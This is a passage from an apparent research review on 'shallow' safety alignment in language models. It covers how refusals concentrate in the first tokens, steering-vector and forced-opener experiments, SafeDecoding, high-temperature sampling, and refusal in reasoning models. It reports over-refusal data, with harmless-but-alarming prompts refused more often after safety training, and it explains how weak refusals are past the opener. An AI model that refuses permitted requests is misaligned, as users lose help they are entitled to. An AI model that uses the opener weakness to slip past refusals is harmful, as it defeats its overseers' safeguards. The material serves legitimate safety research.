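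Real base models also fall well short of the assumption. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. In both kinds of text, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and levelled off at around 0.5. They call this a "soft" version of the assumption, because a refusal can continue in many ways, so 0.5 is high for any one token.

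When $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the push on a later token is still half the maximum. The bound behind the first proposition is also no longer useful, because it limits how strongly the probabilities can respond to changes in the logits to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon} = 1$, and that response can never exceed 0.5 anyway. The propositions are best read as describing an extreme case. In practice, later refusal tokens should produce weaker gradients than the opener, but not negligible ones.

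### The signal-decay account

Bach and colleagues also explain early concentration through gradients, but they attribute it to a token's position rather than its predictability. They propose that attention dilutes the training signal from later tokens because those tokens depend on longer contexts. They also suggest that parameters affecting early positions receive gradients from many terms of the loss, since early tokens influence every later prediction, while a late token contributes little beyond its own term.

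The two accounts differ on how a surprising word late in an answer affects training. According to Lyu and colleagues, it should produce a large gradient, because the base model gives it a low probability. According to Bach and colleagues, its late position should weaken the gradient, even though the word is surprising. Qi and colleagues' training on answers that turn into refusals comes close to testing this, because the turn is surprising and comes after the start. Divergence increased later in the answer, which favours Lyu and colleagues' account but doesn't rule out some weakening with position.

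Dilution over a long path is also doubtful for a transformer, because the prediction at token 200 passes through the same number of layers as the prediction at token 1, and attention connects it directly to any earlier token. The second mechanism is more plausible, but the same parameters process every position, so a gradient that reaches them through an early token can change later predictions too.

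Bach and colleagues support their account by counting the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts, they counted about 45 at the first few positions and 35 from position 15 onwards, compared with 30 and 25 for ordinary instructions. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

These counts are hard to interpret. Bach and colleagues take the high early count as a sign that training is changing the model's preferences, and the remaining late count as a sign that this change is incomplete. Almost any falling curve would fit that reading. They also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from comparing two releases.

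### When the next token no longer affects the outcome

A third gradient argument concerns RLHF. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, starts from a reward that scores the finished answer for harm. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first $t$ tokens. Position $t$ then contributes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

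to the gradient of expected harm, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The covariance is zero if every possible next token leads to the same expected harm.

Suppose a response that starts with "I" has an expected harm of 0.02 and one that starts with "Sure" has an expected harm of 0.9. The choice of first token then produces a strong gradient. Twenty tokens into a refusal, the expected harm might be 0.01 whether the next word is "request" or "question", so that choice produces no gradient. Supervised fine-tuning would still push the model towards whichever word the example contains.

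Young defines the harm horizon as the point after which nothing can change how harmful the answer is, and proves that later positions receive no gradient from the harm score. In practice, the horizon is less sharp. The base version of Llama-2-7B still gave harmful answers 14.4% of the time after "I apologize", so the words that follow an apology must matter. Young's more general result allows for this because its limit on the gradient shrinks gradually as the choice of token has less effect on expected harm.

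Training the opener changes parameters that the model also uses at later positions, so it can shift late predictions as a side effect. Young proves that, beyond the horizon, such shifts are unrelated to harm. A high divergence at token 100 is therefore not enough to show that safety training reached that far, and one would also have to check that refusal words had become more likely there. Young's paper is purely theoretical, and nobody has yet reported measuring both.

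### Training that reaches later tokens

Some newer training methods have large effects well beyond the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages, measuring how much each lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average drop across three models was 3.3 for ordinary DPO and 9.0 for the staged version.

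If these are natural logarithms, even ordinary DPO made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely at those positions. Training described as "shallow" can therefore still change later predictions. DPO trains on the worse answer in each pair as well as the better one, so it can lower the probability of harmful text directly. The measure doesn't show what replaces that text, which could be a refusal or just different wording.

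*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models that write out their reasoning. The training rewards a safety assessment in the reasoning, the absence of harmful content, consistency between the reasoning and the answer, and useful advice. On safety data, the trained model's divergence from the original stayed high throughout the response. On general data it stayed low, which is evidence against a broad drift in the model's predictions.

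Part of the divergence may still come from format. Before the reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the models to follow a fixed sequence, from assessing the request to refusing and offering an alternative. A model that has learned this sequence would differ from the original at many positions, even if it were no more likely to refuse at each one.

### Training method and the layers of the network

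The training method also affects how the refusal signal builds up across layers. Nguyen and colleagues measured the length of the refusal direction at each layer, relative to the average length of the internal state, for each of their three training methods.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the signal peaked between about layers 22 and 30 after training on plain examples or with ORPO, then declined. After training with reasoning, it rose gradually without a sharp peak. In all three model families, the directions from plain examples and from ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning.

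The rise may be gradual only because these models, like those that begin with "Okay", write their reasoning before they refuse. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation, because they compared layers rather than response positions. The ORPO models were also trained on different prompts, so their results cannot be attributed to the training method alone.

In every version, swapping activations had its largest effect in the late layers, which fits Weng and colleagues' finding that late MLP blocks write more refusal after chat training. But adding the refusal direction worked better at the layers where the direction was longest. In the reasoning version of Gemma-2-9B, adding it at layers 22 to 26 reduced harmful answers by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points at the five layers with the largest swapping effects, most of which were later.

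Qwen3-8B trained on plain examples showed a similar gap, 28.2 points versus 10.8, but its score on a general-knowledge test collapsed when the researchers used the layers with the longest direction, so some of its reduction may reflect damaged answers. Gemma's test score stayed stable, which makes its result better evidence that later blocks are needed to turn the signal into a refusal.

### Moving the decision into an assessment phase

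Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, use this concentration by having the model make an explicit decision before it replies. Following their prompt, the model writes a line about the user's intent, then a line with a decision such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the correct decision label at the end of a conversation.

| Safe replies in multi-turn conversations | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
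|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 59.9% | 46.1% |
| With the new prompt | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| With the new prompt and training | 90.4% | 93.4% |

The training also made the models refuse more harmless prompts that sound harmful. On a set of these prompts, the refusal rate rose from 10.0% in the ordinary chat model to 20.4% for Llama, and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

Ma and colleagues then compared the trained model with an untrained model given the same prompt. The divergence now spread over the positions where the model normally writes its assessment, instead of peaking at the first token. It was highest near the decision and faded afterwards. Both models differed sharply from the ordinary chat model at the first token, because the prompt makes them begin with an assessment instead of an answer.

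The peak in the curve may not match where the models would disagree while assessing a request. To compare the models on identical text, Ma and colleagues used an answer from the ordinary chat model that contains no assessment or decision. They marked the position of the decision using other responses, which the new model had written. The peak therefore shows where the models disagree about how to continue an ordinary answer. Measuring along responses that contain an assessment would show whether the two match.

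Other results are more direct evidence that the decision line matters. Removing it from the format and retraining reduced safety more than any other change tested, including removing the assessment. Training on only the tokens up to the decision still made the replies much safer, though it also increased refusals of harmless requests.

Ma and colleagues also repeated the refusal-opener test with the label in place of the opener. When they wrote REFUSE on the decision line, the Llama and Qwen models they hadn't trained gave a safe reply in all 104 test cases. These chat models already had ordinary safety training, so the result doesn't show that a base model would respond to the label the same way. Ma and colleagues' training also made replies safer when the label was wrong, so it did more than teach the models to select the right label.

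## Whether the first token settles the refusal

The first few tokens strongly influence the rest of the answer, as expected if safety training mostly changes those tokens, but a refusal opener doesn't guarantee a refusal. When Kazei made Qwen3-1.7B start 30 wrong answers with "As", its usual refusal opener, only 11 of them became refusals.

People often run together three different claims about the opener:

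- The model chooses it in a single forward pass, meaning one run through all the layers.
- It predicts whether the answer will be a refusal.
- It causes the refusal, so a different first word could have led to a different answer.

### How an emitted token affects the next step

After choosing a token, the model appends it to the text and runs again. At the new position, attention blocks can draw on the new token and on everything the model computed for the request. For a request $x$, the chance of a refusal is therefore

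$$P(\text{refusal}\mid x)=\sum_v P(v\mid x)\,P(\text{refusal}\mid x,v),$$

where $v$ is the first token. The first factor comes from one forward pass. The second measures how far an opener commits the rest of the answer, and it can differ between requests.

In an invented example, a model starts 95% of its answers to harmful requests with "I", and 99% of those answers become refusals. It starts only 2% of its answers to harmless requests with "I", and 5% of those become refusals. If the two kinds of request are equally common, 97% of all answers that start with "I" are refusals. But forcing the answer to a harmless request to start with "I" produces a refusal only 5% of the time. The opener predicts refusals well because the request influences both the opener and what follows it.

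Researchers can test whether the first token causes a refusal or only predicts it by forcing the model to start with a given token. They can also randomly sample several answers to the same request and compare them, because the first token then varies only by chance.

### Predicting a refusal from its opener

In some models, the first token predicts refusal very well, as Epifantsev and colleagues found for "I" in Llama-3.1-8B. Howard and colleagues searched 8,512 refusals from seven models for exceptions, where the answer begins by agreeing and then declines, and found only 31. In 29 of these, the model declined before giving any of the requested content, usually right after offering to help.

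The opener is a less reliable sign of refusal in other models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the share of answers that open with a known refusal phrase with the share that a judge counts as refusals. For GPT-5 mini, which often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, the shares are 32.8% and 20.9%, so at least a third of its refusal-like openings don't lead to a refusal. For Claude Opus 5, the shares are 7.0% and 11.5%, because it starts refusals in a more conversational way that the list of known phrases misses.

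Less formulaic refusals may explain part of the change. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies refusals by their wording, found that 72% of the 144 refusals GPT-4o gave without an explanation were identical. Newer models varied their wording more and gave reasons more often.

A model can open with a refusal phrase and still go on to answer. In Kazei's test, the small model Llama 3.2 3B failed to correctly answer 487 questions about recent events. It refused 475 of them. Its responses to the other 12 also opened like refusals, with phrases such as "I'm not aware of", but then gave a wrong answer.

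Even where the opener predicts refusal well, the model's state already predicts it before the opener is generated. Howard and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the state at the last prompt token to predict whether a model would refuse if it always chose the highest-scoring token. The AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996 in all seven models. This would be expected if the request determines both the opener and the refusal, so accurate prediction from the opener is weak evidence that the opener has any effect of its own.

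### Forcing an opener onto wrong answers

Kazei tested that effect with the knowledge refusals described earlier, which concern events after the model's training data ended. Kazei added a vector along the probe's refusal direction to the state at the last prompt token, just before the final normalization. This was done only once, and Qwen3-1.7B then wrote the rest of the answer normally. The table shows the results for 30 recent-events questions that the model had answered wrongly.

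| Size of the push, relative to the state | Answers that open like a refusal | Answers judged to be refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No push | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

Doubling the push from 0.9 to 1.8 produced no additional refusals, because nearly every answer already had a refusal opener at 0.9. When asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, the model named the wrong director before the push. After the push, it began with "As of 2024" and named a different wrong director.

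Kazei then made the model begin its response with the word "As", without directly altering its internal state. The model refused 37% of the same questions, close to the 30% from pushing the internal state. With only 30 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 54%.

Kazei describes the similar rates as consistent with the whole effect passing through the first token. The experiment's design nearly guarantees this. Kazei added the vector after the last block, so no attention block could carry it to later positions, and it could affect the rest of the answer only by changing the first token. The model also always picked the highest-scoring token, so two runs that start with the same token should continue identically. The small difference in rates probably comes from runs where the added vector produced another opener, such as "There".

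Forcing only the opening word raised refusals from none to about a third, so the opener has a causal effect by itself. But some of that effect may come from disrupting the usual start of the answer. Pushes in random directions at the same two lower strengths led to refusals up to 13% of the time, and forcing "No" instead of "As" led to refusals 27% of the time. A neutral word such as "The" would have been a better control than "No", which can also begin a denial.

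Natural refusals pushed in the same direction all stayed refusals, as expected, since they already began with a refusal opener. After much the same opener, the model refused only about a third of the questions it normally gets wrong. The question must therefore still influence the answer after the first token.

Correct answers were even less likely to become refusals. At the largest push, all 30 opened like refusals, but 53% still gave the correct fact and at most 14% became refusals. Pushing away from refusal turned most natural refusals into wrong answers. In this model, changing the opener can turn an answer into a refusal or a refusal into an answer, but a refusal opener alone usually doesn't produce a refusal.

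Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers in these tests. Claude models later regraded 60 of the altered answers without seeing Qwen's labels. They matched those labels on 85% of the answers and did not tend to label fewer answers as refusals. Qwen's grading is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between openers and refusals.

### A stronger effect in Gemma 2 2B

The same kind of push appeared far more effective in Gemma 2 2B, where 87% of wrong answers became refusals, but that push was about six times as long as the state it changed. When the push was made even longer, the refusal rate fell to 57%, and some answers began with odd phrases that did not fit the question.

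Kazei repeated the test with pushes 0.31 and 0.92 times as long as the state, which turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. These figures are close to those from Qwen3-1.7B, so the 87% probably reflects the size of the push more than a difference between the models.

The push also works differently in Gemma, because Kazei added it at layer 19 of 26. The remaining layers process the changed state, and later tokens can attend to their output, so the push can affect the answer without going through the first token. Forcing the opener as text in Gemma would show how much of the effect comes from the opener, but Kazei ran that control only in Qwen3-1.7B.

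All these results concern questions the model cannot answer. "As of 2024" can also begin a factual answer, whereas "I cannot" leaves less room to go on and help, so forcing an opener may affect safety refusals more. For example, the base models that Qi and colleagues tested rarely gave harmful answers after a full phrase such as "I apologize, but I cannot".

### Changing the first two tokens of a safety answer

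Howard and colleagues came closer to testing safety refusals. They applied SafeDecoding, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, to Llama-3.1-8B. A second model with extra safety training adjusts the scores of the first two tokens. The original model then writes the rest by itself, so the second model can influence the remaining text only through those two tokens.

With this change, the model refused about 63% of the JailbreakBench requests it would otherwise have answered. The table shows how often it answered harmless requests from three collections.

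| Harmless requests from | Ordinary sampling | First two tokens adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 88.1% | 33.9% |
| XSTest | 88.5% | 56.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 93.0% | 70.9% |

This is stronger evidence for causation than the pushes in Qwen3-1.7B, since changing two tokens led to many refusals that would not otherwise have occurred. Two tokens are enough for "I cannot", which commits an answer to refusal more than "As" does.

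The effect still depends on the request. The harmless JailbreakBench requests resemble harmful ones, and many in the other two collections also sound alarming, so the model may already have been close to refusing some of them. The second model also takes the request as input before adjusting the scores, so its adjustments may favor different openers for different requests. Forcing the same opener onto plainly harmless requests would show how much "I cannot" contributes to refusal on its own.

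### Refusals at high temperature

High-temperature sampling changes early tokens by chance. Before the softmax, the model divides each logit by the temperature $T$:

$$P_T(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}.$$

Suppose "I" has a probability of 95% at $T=1$ and one other token has the remaining 5%, so the odds are 19 to 1. At $T=2$, the odds fall to the square root of 19, or about 4.4 to 1, and the probability of "I" drops to 81%. In a real vocabulary, the lost probability is spread over thousands of other tokens, although samplers usually exclude the least likely ones.

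Howard and colleagues took requests that seven models refused when always choosing the most likely token, and sampled new answers at temperature $T=2$. On average, 91.9% of the new answers were still refusals, so the choice of tokens during sampling can change whether a model refuses, but usually doesn't.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 43% of the samples for 91 harmful requests departed from the usual opening within four tokens. About half of these no longer matched any known refusal opening, and the others used different refusal wording.

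Far fewer samples stopped being refusals. On the same benchmark, plus a few harmless requests that the model had refused, about 93% of samples were still refusals. Even if every non-refusal lacked the usual opening, roughly five in six of the samples without that opening must have been refusals. The exact opening therefore can't be necessary for most refusals in this model.

Across all three collections, the form of the answers changed much more than the outcome.

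| Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests it normally refuses | $T=1$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals with a standard opening | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Other refusals | 23.1% | 45.2% |
| Coherent answers that do not refuse | 4.3% | 6.2% |

Many refusals that don't open with "I'm sorry" moralize, offer general advice or state the assistant's purpose before declining. The signal from the request probably keeps making some kind of refusal more likely at each new token, so the model can still refuse after a different opening.

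The internal state does change when a refusal departs from the usual opening. A sparse autoencoder feature near the end of the network, associated with refusal wording, was active at 56% of the first four positions when a sample repeated the usual opening and at 26% when it refused in different words. This may mean the refusal signal is weaker, but the feature may just respond to particular phrases.

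Howard and colleagues protect refusals by using the opening of an answer to predict whether the model will refuse. Their method first writes a short trial answer, always choosing the most likely token. If the trial keeps matching a known refusal opening, the model completes it and returns that answer. Otherwise, the method discards the trial and samples from the original prompt. This raised the average share of refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%. The gain depends more on the opening predicting a refusal than on it causing one, because the method returns the whole trial refusal instead of forcing an opening onto a sampled answer.

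### Refusal words during reasoning

In an ordinary chat model, the opener is the first thing the model writes, so a single forward pass over the prompt determines it. A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before its answer, so the single pass that computes its opener can also use that reasoning.

Weng and colleagues measured how much more MLP blocks raised refusal words for harmful requests than for harmless ones in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. They did this at the start of the response, at several points in the reasoning, and at the start of the answer. The total stayed low throughout the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the start of the answer. In Qwen3-8B, it was at most 1.73 at the three points within the reasoning and 18.72 at the start of the answer.

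The jump also occurred with reasoning turned off. The median at the answer onset was 13.94 for MLP blocks and −1.47 for attention blocks. The template in this mode still contains an empty reasoning section, so Weng and colleagues could compare the start of the response with the start of the visible answer. In the two models they examined closely, refusal writing was stronger at the start of the visible answer under all four word lists. Refusal writing seems to depend on reaching the place where an answer belongs, even when the model has written no reasoning.

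Linear probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests better than chance at every point measured, though their accuracy dropped in the middle of the reasoning and recovered at the answer onset. The models therefore keep information about harm for a long time without making the refusal words that begin an answer more likely.

The measure compares words such as "I" and "Sorry" with words such as "Sure" and "Here". Halfway through a sentence of reasoning, the next word is unlikely to be any of these, even if the model has just written that it should refuse. The low values during reasoning therefore do not show that the model is still undecided. The timeline is good evidence about when the model prepares the opening words of a refusal, but much weaker evidence about when it decides to refuse.

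*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) reports a different pattern over the same period, using a probe trained to tell refusals from ordinary answers and applied throughout the reasoning. In reasoning models with poor safety training, the probe's score rose and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop, and in some the score rose.

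The probe may partly detect harmful subjects, because its examples of refusals came from harmful requests and its examples of ordinary answers came from general conversation. Even so, a late change in the internal state appears to affect the outcome. When Yin and colleagues weakened a small set of attention heads that lowered the score, harmful answers in the poorly trained models fell below 10%. When the answer began, the reasoning alone had not yet determined whether those models would refuse.

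### How much the reasoning text decides

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested how written reasoning affects refusal. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five pieces of reasoning and five answers from each piece. They scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If refusal depended only on the prompt, answers from the same reasoning would vary as much as answers from different reasoning.

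In all four models, answers varied much less when they followed the same reasoning. The standard deviation fell to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B, so its reasoning almost completely determined whether it refused. But that model refused most of the prompts, so its variation was already low.

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied 32 prompts for which the outcome depended strongly on the model's reasoning. In a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence of the reasoning often settled whether the model refused. For one request about identity theft, all 15 continuations ended in refusal when the first sentence described someone asking the model for this help. Two other first sentences with nearly the same meaning, which began with trying to figure out how someone might do it, mostly led to compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

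So the first words can matter a great deal in a reasoning model too, but they may be the first words of the reasoning. By the time the answer begins, the reasoning can already have largely determined whether it opens with a refusal. The 32 prompts were chosen because their outcomes vary, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

### One addition or many in Sarvam-30B

Sarvam-30B, which also reasons before it answers, seems at first to contradict the idea that one pass can produce a refusal opener. Kompella and Mahajan found that adding the harm direction once at layer 10 raised the log-probability of refusal words by 1.7 nats (units of natural logarithm) at that layer but lowered it by 1.3 nats at the output.

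They then added the direction at layer 10 for every token the model wrote. This made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests in five Indian languages that it had previously answered. A random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of them, and the harm direction made it refuse only 4% of harmless requests. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model turns detected harm into a refusal over many steps of generation.

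A simple explanation is that the added direction may make the model slightly more likely, at each step of its written reasoning, to write that the request is harmful. Once it does, those words stay in the text and influence every later step. For example, if the addition gave each of 100 reasoning steps a 1% chance of turning the text towards refusal, and the text never turned back, the chance of it turning at some point would be $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

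The single-pass test may also have measured refusal words at a position where the model was very unlikely to write one. Without the addition, their log-probability at the output was −38.4, a probability of about 2 in $10^{17}$. The model was evidently about to write something else, perhaps the start of its reasoning. A change of one or two nats there is weak evidence of how the model would open its answer.

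The two tests also measured different effects. The single addition changed a token's probability in one pass, while the repeated additions changed complete answers. Adding the direction once and then letting the model finish its answer would be a fairer comparison.

In further tests of repeated addition, the refusal rate was 93% at layer 8, 80% at layer 10 and 29% at layer 14. Kompella and Mahajan take the drop as a sign that the model commits to refusing or answering around layers 11 and 12. But in their main result the rate at layer 10 was 65%, which is 15 points lower, so differences of this size between neighbouring layers may partly be noise.

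They acknowledge that a model without written reasoning might behave differently. Their second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, ran without reasoning, but they did not use it to compare single and repeated additions. Adding the harm direction to Sarvam-30B only during the reasoning, and in a separate run only from the start of the answer, would show whether the refusals come from the written reasoning or from the forward pass that chooses the answer's first token.
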